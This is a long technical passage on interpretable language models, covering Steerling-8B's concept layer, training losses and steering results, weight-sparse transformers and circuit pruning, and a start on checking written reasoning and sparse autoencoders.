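The first term splits further into one contribution per concept. Suppose the model is writing about a rented flat, and the direction for the concept "tenant–landlord law" adds 2.5 points to the score of "lease" at full strength. At a strength of 0.8, the concept contributes 2.0 points. Setting its strength to 0 while holding everything else fixed removes exactly those 2.0 points, which divides the odds of "lease" against any unaffected token by e², or about 7.4. A user can calculate this in advance, as the doctor could with the asthma term.

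Guide Labs defines the residual ε as h minus the other two parts, so the three always add up to h, even if the concept strengths are random numbers. The split therefore doesn't change an ordinary prediction, because the final step receives the same h as it would without the concept layer. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) describes the same steps, in which Steerling removes the concept information from the hidden state and then adds it back. Steerling is therefore not a bottleneck like the bird models, whose last layer receives only the concept scores. An edit to a concept works only if the residual keeps its old value, because recalculating the residual would restore the deleted contribution.

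The split also covers only the last step. The network that produces h has about eight billion weights and remains a black box, so a user can see that "tenant–landlord law" raised the score of "lease" but not how the network detected that concept. Guide Labs says it does not claim that the whole model is understandable. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) puts concept stages at several depths of a text classifier, which could show more of how the classifier reaches its result, but the classifier does not generate text.

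Steerling also retrieves training passages related to its output. The release announcement, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), described these as the data that "drove the output". The August paper claims only that the model represents the passages as similar to the output, since finding out whether a passage influenced the output would require estimating what the model would have learned without it.

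### What each training loss is for

Because the split is exact whatever the concepts represent, Guide Labs has to train the model to make it meaningful. It minimises the sum of four losses:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{LM}}+\lambda_1\mathcal L_{\text{concept}}+\lambda_2\mathcal L_{\text{rec}}+\lambda_3\mathcal L_{\text{indep}}.$$

The first is the ordinary language-modelling loss, which measures how well the model fills in the blanks. It keeps the text fluent and accurate.

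The concept loss ties each known concept to its name. Each label covers a chunk of text, typically 150 tokens or a little more, and indicates that a concept appears in the chunk but not where. The model therefore combines its estimates for the individual tokens into a probability that the concept appears at least once. If the estimates for three tokens are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the combined probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64, and the loss compares this with the chunk's label.

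The reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to represent whatever the known ones miss. Guide Labs subtracts the correctly labelled known concepts from h and penalises any difference between the remainder and û. If the known concepts were always right and û matched the remainder perfectly, the residual would be zero.

The independence loss penalises correlations between k̂ and û, which discourages the unknown concepts from duplicating the known ones. Without it, an unknown concept could also encode "tenant–landlord law", and deleting the named concept would have little effect, just as the birdwatcher's correction to the goldfinch's wings had little effect in the model with a residual.

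In addition to the losses, Guide Labs randomly drops the residual during training to keep the model from depending on it too heavily. To limit leakage, it also replaces predicted known concepts with the true labels, always at the start of training and half of the time later on. It phases out these replacements in the final stretch of training because true labels aren't available when the model is in use.

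### How much goes through the named concepts

To check the results, Guide Labs calculates four metrics after pretraining, again after *mid-training* (a further 150 billion tokens of text with adjusted settings) and again after training the model to follow instructions.

| Metric | Better if | Pretrained | Mid-trained | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
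| Concept independence loss | lower | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Concept contribution | higher | 85.1% | 87.6% | 89.3% |
| Known concept alignment (1 to 5) | higher | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

*Concept contribution* is the one that matters most for claims about transparency. It measures how much of a token's score comes from concepts instead of the residual:

$$\frac{|\text{known}|+|\text{unknown}|}{|\text{known}|+|\text{unknown}|+|\text{residual}|}.$$

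The numerator of the concept contribution includes unknown concepts as well as known ones. Suppose that known concepts add 3.1 to the score of "lease", unknown concepts add 5.0 and the residual adds 1.2. The concept contribution is then 8.1/9.3, or 87 per cent, but known concepts account for only 3.1/9.3, or a third. Another model could have the same 87 per cent with nearly all of it from known concepts. Guide Labs' figures for the finished model combine the two kinds, as does the "over 84 per cent" in its release announcement, so the share from known concepts cannot be worked out from them. That share is no harder to calculate, and publishing it would make the claim much easier to assess.

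Using absolute values can also make the figure misleading. Suppose known concepts add 4, unknown concepts subtract 4 and the residual adds 1. The final score of 1 equals the residual's contribution, but the concept contribution is calculated as 8 out of 9, or 89 per cent.

Some unknown concepts are readable. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes one that responds to British spelling, one that responds to "you" in six languages and one that responds to broken Unicode characters. But somebody had to work out these meanings after training, so they are post-hoc explanations of parts that the model's builders did not name. Many of the unknown concepts must overlap, because Guide Labs saves memory by building all 101,196 directions from 256 underlying ones.

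The *concept loss* metric applies the training loss to new text. Its value of 0.002 is weak evidence that the model detects concepts well, because almost every concept is absent from almost every chunk. If a typical chunk had ten of the 33,732 concepts, a model that gave every concept the same tiny probability would score about 0.003. The release announcement gives a more informative figure, an AUC of 96.2 per cent for detecting known concepts in new text.

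*Concept independence loss* measures how strongly the known and unknown parts vary together. Mid-training reduced it by 19 per cent, but instruction tuning then raised it by 85 per cent, so the two parts overlap most in the version people would use as an assistant. Guide Labs suggests that concepts may be harder to predict in conversations, where a question and its answer can involve different concepts. The metric detects only linear relationships, so a low value does not rule out nonlinear duplication.

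Guide Labs measures *known concept alignment* by listing the tokens whose scores each concept raises most and having another language model rate, from 1 to 5, how well they fit the concept's name. For "academic publishers", tokens such as "Wiley" and "ISBN" count as good matches. The average rating is about 3.8. Because the main training losses don't directly reward a good fit, this is some evidence that the names describe what the concepts do to the output. The average also means that many concepts have a fair number of unrelated tokens on their lists.

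### Why the residual stayed

Guide Labs could have raised concept contribution to 100 per cent by removing the residual. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes such a design, in which only known and unknown concepts reach the final step. The August paper reports that its developers compared versions with and without the residual in small-scale tests, and kept it because removing it lost too much capability.

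This seems to conflict with the release announcement, which says that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. Both can be true, because many standard benchmarks require a model to choose among a few given answers, and a model may rank those correctly without the fine detail it needs to write good text. The small-scale test also involved training a model without a residual from the beginning. Still, the developers' decision is stronger evidence of how much performance depends on the residual, because they had good reason to leave it out if they could.

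### Pairs of models with and without concepts

The most direct evidence of how the concept layer affects performance comes from smaller models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* compares two types of language model, one that writes from left to right (autoregressive) and one that fills in blanks (diffusion), each with and without a concept layer. For each of these four families, Guide Labs trained models of four to six sizes at each of four levels of computation. It estimated the lowest loss achievable at each level and fitted a curve, L = aC^α, where L is that loss and C is the amount of computation. A more negative α means that loss falls faster as computation grows. It used a separate formula to estimate the loss that would remain with unlimited computation.

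| Model family | Exponent α | Estimated floor (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | −0.060 | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Autoregressive with concepts | −0.070 | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

Guide Labs concludes that concepts impose "a small, fixed offset rather than a penalty that compounds with scale". The scaling exponents are evidence against a growing penalty, at least over the range tested. With ten times the computation, the loss falls by about 13 per cent for ordinary autoregressive models and 15 per cent for those with concepts.

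But the exponents don't fit a fixed percentage increase in loss from adding concepts either, because both curves in each pair would then have the same exponent. Taken literally, the table implies that models with concepts would eventually overtake those without, which is hard to believe. Guide Labs attributes the difference in exponents to the smallest models, where the concept layer is so large relative to the rest that it worsens their performance. The layer makes up 89 per cent of the weights in the smallest model and about 4 per cent in Steerling. The penalty therefore seems to shrink as models grow, but the curves don't show where it settles. The intervals around the floors are too wide to determine this, with the one for diffusion models with concepts running from 0.14 to 2.47.

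The paper lists computation levels from 6 × 10¹⁸ to about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of roughly 50 rather than the three orders of magnitude it refers to. The levels also differ between the families, and the largest runs with concepts used three times as much computation as the largest runs without them. Steerling used about 250 times as much as the largest of these runs.

Guide Labs used the small models to predict Steerling's loss. The prediction was 2.61 and the actual loss was 2.72, which is fairly close for an extrapolation from much smaller models. This shows that the developers can forecast the loss of a model with concepts, but not how much performance is lost by adding concepts at this size. Measuring that would require an 8-billion-parameter model without concepts, trained on the same data with the same computation, which Guide Labs did not train. Steerling's pretraining took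 about 161,000 GPU-hours, and training a matched model would have nearly doubled that total.

Earlier results agree with the new ones. Ismail and colleagues compared models with and without concepts at three sizes each, and the average scores on five benchmarks nearly overlapped throughout training. They called interpretability a "fixed tax". Those models had no residual, though, so the near-overlap is hard to reconcile with the later finding that removing the residual reduces capability too much.

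The concept layer will remain a small part of larger models only if the list of concepts does not grow. Each known concept needs two sets of 4,096 weights, one to detect it and one to represent its direction. Guide Labs hopes to reach millions of concepts, and a million known ones in this design would add about eight billion weights, as many as the rest of Steerling has.

The paper also reports that all four interpretability metrics improved with more computation, though the trends are noisy and one depends on how it is fitted. Extrapolating from the small models using computation alone gave a predicted independence loss of 2.16 for Steerling, so the actual 1.55 looks better than expected. A formula that accounts for model size and training data separately fits the small models more closely, but it predicted 0.62, which makes 1.55 look much worse than expected. Concept contribution was 87.6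 per cent, below the 91.5 per cent predicted from the computation-only trend.

### How Steerling compares with other language models

Guide Labs compared Steerling with open models of similar size on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, using seven tests for the base models and six for the instruction-tuned versions. The table shows average scores in per cent.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
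|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not reported |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The other base models used between two and 16 times as much computation as Steerling. Steerling's average is about 11 per cent below theirs, which Guide Labs reasonably calls competitive for the money spent. The instruction-tuned version is 26 per cent below the average of the five models it was compared with.

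None of these differences can be attributed to the concept layer, because the models differ in many other ways. Steerling's lead over LLaMA 2, for example, depends on a single test of school mathematics, where it scored 44.4 per cent and LLaMA 2 scored 13.1. Without that test, LLaMA 2 would be about one point ahead. Steerling had scored 14.0 on the test before mid-training, which included 16 billion tokens of mathematical text. Its advantage there probably comes from the training data, which another developer could also use to train an opaque model.

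Other choices lowered Steerling's scores. During pretraining, Guide Labs gradually increased the share of tokens it hid, until the model often had to work with most of the text missing. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about a quarter from their peak. Mid-training went back to a more even mixture and raised the MMLU score from about 30 to 46 per cent. An opaque diffusion model trained on the same schedule might have lost just as much, so the drop is not evidence that interpretability lowers scores.

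The difference in computation also makes the comparison with LLaMA 3 hard to interpret. Steerling might have caught up if it had trained for longer, or its concepts might have kept it behind. The benchmark table shows only that a language model with a concept layer can perform at about the level of older open models of its size.

### Steering with a concept's direction

*Steering* means changing a model's output by adding or removing an internal direction while it runs. With most language models, researchers first have to estimate a direction for a concept from examples. Steerling already has one for each concept. To steer towards concept c, Guide Labs scales its direction to length 1, which gives e_c, and adds it to the hidden state at every position that is still blank:

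$$h_t^{(l)}\leftarrow h_t^{(l)}+\gamma e_c\qquad\text{for every layer }l\ge L_{\text{inj}}.$$

The injection starts at layer L_inj of the network and repeats in every later layer. Its strength, γ, depends on the concept. For example, if a direction of length 1 raises the score of its most affected token by 0.5, and the developers want a maximum rise of 5, they set γ to 10.

This procedure loses much of the predictability that the concept layer offers. Users can calculate the exact effect of editing a concept's strength in the final step, but an injection in an earlier layer passes through the rest of the opaque network, which may amplify it, weaken it or turn it into something else. Concepts can also interfere with one another, because 33,732 directions cannot all be independent in 4,096 dimensions.

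To steer away from a concept, Guide Labs injects the concept's direction with a minus sign and lowers the scores of only the tokens that the concept favours. Subtracting the concept's entire contribution to the scores would also raise the score of every token that the concept normally suppresses. When the developers tried this with "academic and commercial publishing", the model began to favour unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints".

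In an early demonstration, *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026), a model steered towards tenant–landlord law continued a neutral list of "things to do before you start" with legal content. Across 100 concepts with 20 prompts each, steering raised the presence of the concept from 0.02 to 0.78 out of 2 and lowered the quality of the text from 1.63 to 1.37 out of 2, as rated by another language model. Nguyen presented steering as an alternative to prompting but did not test whether asking for the concept would have worked better.

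The August paper makes that comparison, using 72 randomly chosen concepts. For prompting, the developers put the concept's name and description before the text. The harmonic mean in the last column is low if either rating is low, so a method cannot score well by filling the text with the concept if the text then makes little sense.

| Method | Concept (0–2) | Quality (0–2) | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
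| No steering, before mid-training | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Prompting, before mid-training | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering, before mid-training | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Steering, after mid-training | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Before mid-training, steering put more of the concept into the text than prompting did, but the text was much worse. About a third of the concepts, mostly rarer ones, never became active at any steering strength. According to the developers, this was because the model's training had not included injections, so it had not learned to respond to them.

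They therefore added four short phases of steering practice near the start of mid-training. They used about 400 million tokens of text, labelled to show which tokens expressed each concept, and injected the concept's direction at those positions. One new loss trained the model to activate the concept in its concept layer, and another trained it to give more probability to words typical of the concept. The second was needed because a fully active concept can still favour filler words.

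A trial on 10 billion tokens separated the effect of steering practice from the rest of mid-training. Mid-training without the practice raised the harmonic mean from 1.020 to 1.088, and adding it raised the mean to 1.189, mostly by improving the quality of the text. Scores on five ordinary benchmarks hardly changed. The full 150-billion-token run ended at 1.148, slightly below the trial. The trial used a different mixture of data, but some of the effect may also have faded in the full run, because the steering practice came early and a long stretch of ordinary training followed.

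Even after mid-training, steering scored slightly below what prompting had achieved before it. The results for the mid-trained model do not include prompting, which may have improved as well. On this test, a user who wants text about a given concept would do about as well by asking for it in a prompt. Steering might still be preferable where a prompt is easy to override or where a user wants to suppress a concept, but these scores cover only adding one. The scores also come from the base model. Guide Labs left the two steering losses out of instruction tuning, and the metrics it reports for the resulting assistant do not include steering.

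### An independent test on medical messages

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether Steerling's concepts could be used to correct its mistakes. They gave the model 400 short medical cases, 144 of which described a hazard that needed action, such as a dangerous combination of drugs. Three physicians had agreed on the correct answers. Steerling flagged 51 of the hazards and missed 93.

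The researchers then worked with 132 hazards from physician-written cases. Steerling had found 47 of them and missed 85. For each type of hazard, the researchers identified the 20 concepts whose strength differed most between the found and missed hazards, and overwrote their values. The best of the five settings they tried was, oddly, the one that switched the hazard concepts off. It corrected 17 of the 85 misses but lost 25 of the 47 hazards that the model had found. Overwriting randomly chosen concepts instead corrected 26 and lost 29. The difference between these results and the best setting's was not statistically significant.

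This is a poor result for a model that Guide Labs promotes for its controllability, but the test is limited evidence. Steerling could barely do the task to begin with, flagging 35 per cent of the hazards and 30 per cent of the harmless cases, so there may have been little medical judgement for the concepts to bring out. The test also relied on a written instruction to assess each case, and the version released in February 2026 had not been trained to follow instructions.

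Much of the change may also have been due to chance. Basu and colleagues generated the original answers with random sampling, and they mention turning it off only for other methods in the study. A model that answered every case again, independently of its first answers but flagging hazards at the same rate, would on average correct about 30 of the misses and lose about 30 of the hits. The results with random concepts are very close to these numbers.

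Basu and colleagues attribute the failure to the concepts contributing very little to the model's computation, because 99.92 per cent of the concept strengths were below 0.01. But Steerling is designed to have nearly all its concepts switched off. After mid-training it builds each prediction from at most 32 known concepts, and the remaining 0.08 per cent of 33,732 concepts is about 27. Those few active concepts could still contribute a great deal. The share of each score that comes from named concepts would be a better test of the explanation, but Guide Labs' results don't include that figure either.

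The experiment also used a different method from Guide Labs' own steering tests. It overwrote values in the concept layer, whereas Guide Labs injects directions into the network before that layer, partly because the model was trained to respond to them. The study gives users reason to doubt that changing a concept's value will correct a wrong answer, but it did not test the injection method.

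## Networks with few connections

Steerling's concept layer makes the last step of a prediction readable, but the eight billion weights behind it stay opaque. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to simplify the whole network instead. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small language models in which most weights are exactly zero. A zero weight connects nothing, so each part of the network interacts with only a few others, and a person has some chance of tracing what they do together. Researchers still have to work out what each part means, because nobody names the parts in advance.

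In an ordinary, or *dense*, language model, nearly every weight is non-zero, and a single neuron (a unit that calculates one number from its inputs) often responds to many unrelated things. A common explanation is *superposition*, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. This takes many connections, so limiting their number favors keeping each feature in one place.

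### Training with mostly zeros

The models are transformers, the usual design for language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, or *channels*, for each token, and every layer reads from this list and adds to it. Attention layers copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. The MLP layers between them process each token separately with a set of neurons.

Each training step first adjusts all the weights in the usual way to improve the model's predictions. The algorithm then keeps only the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. For example, if it can keep two of the five weights 0.9, −0.7, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.05, it keeps 0.9 and −0.7. The other three are still updated at the next step, so one of them can replace a kept weight if its absolute value becomes larger.

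The network starts out fully dense, and the limit on non-zero weights tightens gradually, usually reaching its final value halfway through training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 remains non-zero. Gao and colleagues also set about three-quarters of the *activations* to zero. These are the values that neurons and channels take for a particular token. They trained the models on Python code generated by two of OpenAI's own models, including a portion they kept especially simple and repetitive.

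### Cutting out a circuit

A *circuit* is a small set of a network's parts that is enough to perform one task. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it.

To find a circuit, a pruning algorithm decides which *nodes* to keep. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention layer, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the main list. The algorithm freezes every other node at its average value over the training data, so that it no longer responds to the input. It looks for the choice that minimises

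$$\text{task loss}+k\sum_i m_i,$$

where m_i is 1 if node i stays and 0 if it goes, and a larger k favours smaller circuits. The circuit has to reach a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 per cent for the right answer.

The non-zero weights between the surviving nodes are the circuit's *edges*. The main measure of interpretability is the average number of edges across the 20 tasks. The sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges, on average, as those of a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. Freezing only the circuit's nodes severely damaged performance, so those nodes were necessary.

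A small circuit can still be hard to understand, so the researchers interpreted three by hand. They chose circuits that looked simple and spent about a day on each.

### Closing a quotation

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the opening quotation mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects that a mark is present. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

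A later attention layer uses the first neuron's signal to select a token and the second's as the value to copy from it. When the model reaches the end of the string, it attends to the opening quotation mark and copies the positive or negative value forward. A positive value raises the score of the double mark, and a negative value raises the score of the single one.

This is a complete account of how the pruned model does the task. But the two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of the circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only nine of them. Some nodes also respond to other things in ordinary code.

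### Counting brackets, and predicting a mistake

In another task, the model has to close a Python list with one bracket, or with two if the list sits inside another. The circuit detects each opening bracket, and an attention layer averages this signal over all the tokens so far. A second attention layer checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list.

An average is a poor way to count brackets because it also depends on the length of the text. Suppose the model treats a list as nested when the average is above 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets among ten tokens has an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes it with two brackets. If the same list runs to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05, and we would expect the model to wrongly use one. We would also expect unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a simple list to make the model close the list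 with two brackets instead of one.

Gao and colleagues tested both predictions, and the model made both mistakes. The error on long lists occurred in the full, unpruned model, and dense models of similar capability made it too. The successful predictions are better evidence than circuit size, because the researchers used their description to predict behaviour on inputs that were not involved in finding the circuit. But the description covers only part of the computation. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and it omits other components with a further 1,217 edges.

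### What sparsity costs

With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made a model's predictions worse and its circuits smaller. Widening the network while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improved predictions and made circuits smaller. A wider network has more possible connections, and each neuron uses fewer of them. Training on more text improved predictions but generally made circuits larger. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

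Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar capability, both to train and to run. The paper's appendix gives two reasons why the gap is hard to close. AI chips get most of their speed from hardware that multiplies solid blocks of numbers. On the widely used H100, this hardware performs about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. The zeros in a sparse model's matrices are scattered, so the chip must either multiply them too or use its slower hardware. Training must also update every weight, including the zeros, to determine which to keep.

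Better software could make such models more efficient, but Gao and colleagues think they will never be as efficient as dense ones and are unlikely to reach the capabilities of the most advanced systems. (Guide Labs' concept layer, a much looser constraint, seemed to reduce efficiency far less as models grew.) They hope instead to build readable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, and to learn from them what to look for in larger ones. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, by a member of the team, describes having to pretrain a new model as "a downside of our approach".

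### Whether pruning finds the real circuit

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the main experiment with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one on two of three tasks, but only some did on the third. Drori then asked whether the pruned circuits matched what the full models were doing.

One test used a nonsense task in which the circuit had to predict "is" after a sentence opening with a male name, such as "when Leo …", and "when" after one with a female name. No model had learned to do this, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 per cent of the time. The real version of the task, predicting "he" or "she", needed about ten nodes. Freezing enough nodes can apparently create a behaviour as well as isolate an existing one.

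In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" in sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged …", where the pronoun refers to the first person named. Drori pruned the model using only sentences with one man and one woman. On such sentences, a circuit can succeed by finding the second person's gender and choosing the opposite. Many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that almost always failed when both people had the same gender. The full model gave the right answer an average probability of 81 per cent on those same-gender sentences, so it must have been using a different method.

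Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, not that sparse training is. Drori's experiments also fixed deleted nodes at zero, whereas Gao and colleagues fixed them at their average values. Drori suspects that using averages may give more faithful but larger circuits. The criticism affects the bracket result less than most because Gao and colleagues confirmed that result on the full model. A user who edits a model based only on a pruned circuit could change a part that does something different in the full network.

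### What single weights do

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid pruning by studying one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero, find the places in a text where the model's predictions change most, and give these to a second language model. The second model writes up to 100 short Python tests meant to identify such places, for example "the current word is *import* or *from*".

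To score a test f, they turn the weight off everywhere except where f holds, and calculate

$$\text{recovery}(f)=1-\frac{L_f-L_0}{L_{\text{off}}-L_0},$$

where L₀ is the model's normal loss, L_off the loss with the weight off everywhere, and L_f the loss with the weight on only where f holds. Suppose these are 2.000, 2.010 and 2.001. The recovery is 0.9, so the test covers 90 per cent of the weight's effect. They then do the reverse, turning the weight on only where f does *not* hold, which should recover almost nothing. A weight passes if the first figure is at least 0.75 and the second at most 0.25, provided that f holds in no more than half of all places.

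The table shows how many non-zero weights passed the tests on the text used to write them, and how many passed reliably on ten new samples.

| Model | Same text | New text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models make the fairest comparison because they share a design and training data. The sparse model has about six times the share of readable weights as the other. The abstract's range of 12 to 31 per cent for sparse models does not match these results. About a quarter of the sparse models' most influential weights were readable.

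Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that most parameters in the sparse models have an explanation if one counts the zeros. This is true but uninformative, because about 99 per cent of the weights in Gao and colleagues' model are zero and would count as explained even if nobody understood the rest. The method also shows when a weight matters but not what it does. Most of the successful tests involve a single token, so they would miss, for example, a weight that matters only inside an unfinished string. The true share of understandable weights could therefore be higher.

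### Bridges to an existing model

Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with *bridges*, pairs of maps before each attention and MLP layer that convert the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. They penalized inaccurate conversions during training. They also ran hybrids that start in one model and switch to the other at a bridge, and trained the sparse model and the bridges to make the hybrids' predictions resemble the dense model's.

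In one test, the researchers gave the models a string that began with a double quotation mark. They found the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and moved its value towards that for a single mark. A bridge converted this edit into a change in the dense model's activations, and the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A second edit made the dense model treat `return True` more like `while True`, which needs a colon after it, but the effect was weaker.

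The dense model had only four layers, and the researchers chose both channels by hand. The edits show that a readable part of one model can provide a way to control another, but the dense model may still reach its answers by different steps.

### Attempts at larger scale

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) still lists unstable training and scalability as the main limitations of weight-sparse models. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a weight-sparse model the size of GPT-2 Small, with 26.8 million non-zero weights. On two of four tasks, freezing the model's circuits hardly hurt performance or even improved it, so the circuits did not contain what the model needed for those tasks. But only about 68 per cent of the model's weights were zero, which is a mild sparsity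 constraint.

Yan and colleagues got better results by starting with the trained dense model. They replaced each of its 48 main weight matrices with the product of two sparse ones, then adjusted the non-zero values. The resulting model matched the sparse model's loss with under 1 per cent of the training text, and its circuits worked on all four tasks.

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) retrained existing models to use fewer attention connections between tokens, instead of limiting the weights. A model with seven billion weights kept 0.44 per cent of these connections, while its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Circuits in the retrained models had up to 100 times fewer edges between components, but those components include whole MLP layers, which remain dense.

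In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) limit how many features can be active at once. Their model calculates each feature's direction from the feature's number when needed, which avoids storing a huge table of directions. Their largest model has 1.3 billion weights, and they estimate that training it takes 8 to 14 times as much compute as training an equally capable dense model. That is far less than the 100 to 1,000 times for sparse weights, but the connections between features stay dense, so their interactions may be harder to trace.

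Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, measured how width can compensate for this kind of limit. They trained 35 small models on children's stories, varying the width of the MLP layers (M) and, in most of them, the number of neurons that could be active at once (K). The loss approximately followed

$$L=1.696\,M^{-0.038}K^{-0.015}.$$

Cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3 per cent, and making the layers about 2.3 times wider cancels the increase. In the main model, which had 8,192 neurons per layer and allowed eight to be active, another language model's descriptions of neurons correctly predicted whether they would be active 86.6 per cent of the time, compared with 60.5 per cent for a dense model with the same loss and 50 per cent for guessing. These results come from five-layer models of children's stories, so they are limited evidence of what larger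 systems would lose.

### What a user could change

Anyone can browse the neurons of one of OpenAI's sparse models on a public website, Neuronpedia's *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*. In principle, a user could also disable a circuit, or reverse the connection that carries the type of quotation mark so that the model closes every string with the wrong one. The user could easily predict the effect on strings, but not on everything else the model does, because the same parts have 32 connections that the circuit does not use.

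Researchers have made a few edits of this kind. Korznikov and colleagues found a neuron that responds to a character's hunger and set its value strongly negative. The model became much less likely to complete "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to" with "eat" and more likely to use verbs such as "spin". Yan and colleagues edited GPT-2 to favor "down" more strongly over "left" as the opposite of "up". The edit multiplied the odds of "down" against "left" by about 1.24 and barely changed the answers to seven unrelated prompts.

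These were specialists working on behaviours they had chosen. Nobody has shown a non-specialist making a useful change to a sparse language model, as physicians did with the curves in GAM Changer. A doctor would first have to find the relevant circuit, work out what its nodes represent and check that they do the same thing in the full network. She would also probably want to change something more complex than quotation marks, such as how cautiously the model discusses drug doses. Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models to be extremely large, and think people may need automated tools to understand them.

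## What users can see and change in a general-purpose model

Most people who use a language model use a dense one that nobody designed to be readable. They still change its behaviour constantly, usually by typing an instruction. Customers of a closed system can see only text, while someone who has the weights can record every number the model calculates and use several tools to interpret those numbers.

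### Written reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer. A loan officer who pastes in an application might get a page that compares the applicant's debts with their income, discusses a missed payment and recommends a refusal. She needs no training to read it, and the model can write out similar steps for almost any task.

The steps become part of the model's input when it writes the answer, so they can influence the result. But its activations can also carry information that never appears in the text, much as a residual carries information past a concept layer.

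The officer can test for this by changing one detail of the application at a time. If deleting the applicant's postcode reliably turns the refusal into an approval, but the written steps never mentioned the postcode, then the steps left out something that affected the decision. Barez and colleagues list such tests, along with experiments on the model's activations, among the promising ways to check written reasoning. Customers of a closed system can run only the tests that change the input.

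The method also depends on models continuing to write down their reasoning. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

### How a sparse autoencoder splits activations into features

People with the weights can look at the activations directly, but superposition mixes many features together in each one. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small second network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It takes the list of activations h at one point in the model and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions, chosen from a much larger set:

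$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here z lists the strength of each feature, and σ sets most of these strengths to zero. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, and ĥ is the reconstruction. In the standard version, training minimises

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i|z_i|.$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises the total strength of the features. Suppose the activations are (3, 4) and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could use the first direction at strength 3 and the second at strength 4, a total of 7. It could also use the third alone at strength 5, which gives the same reconstruction with a smaller penalty. If the model often produces activations along that third direction, the autoencoder therefore tends to learn a separate feature for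 it.

Another language model usually proposes a label for each feature after it has been learned, based on the passages that activate it most strongly, so the label is a post-hoc explanation. Barez and colleagues describe several problems with this approach. In a poorly tuned autoencoder, 10 to 50 per cent of the features may never activate. A general feature can also miss cases that a more specific one has taken over. For example, a feature for words starting with S may not activate on "short" because "short" has its own feature.

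Retraining the autoencoder on the same data with a different random start often reproduces fewer than half of its features. A list of features is therefore only one possible description of the model's activations.

### Features that are readable and features that work

A user who wants to change a model needs features she can both understand and use. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) measured both properties for 65,536 features from CLIP, a network that processes images for many vision-language models. They scored interpretability by how well each feature's activity across a set of images matched a named concept.

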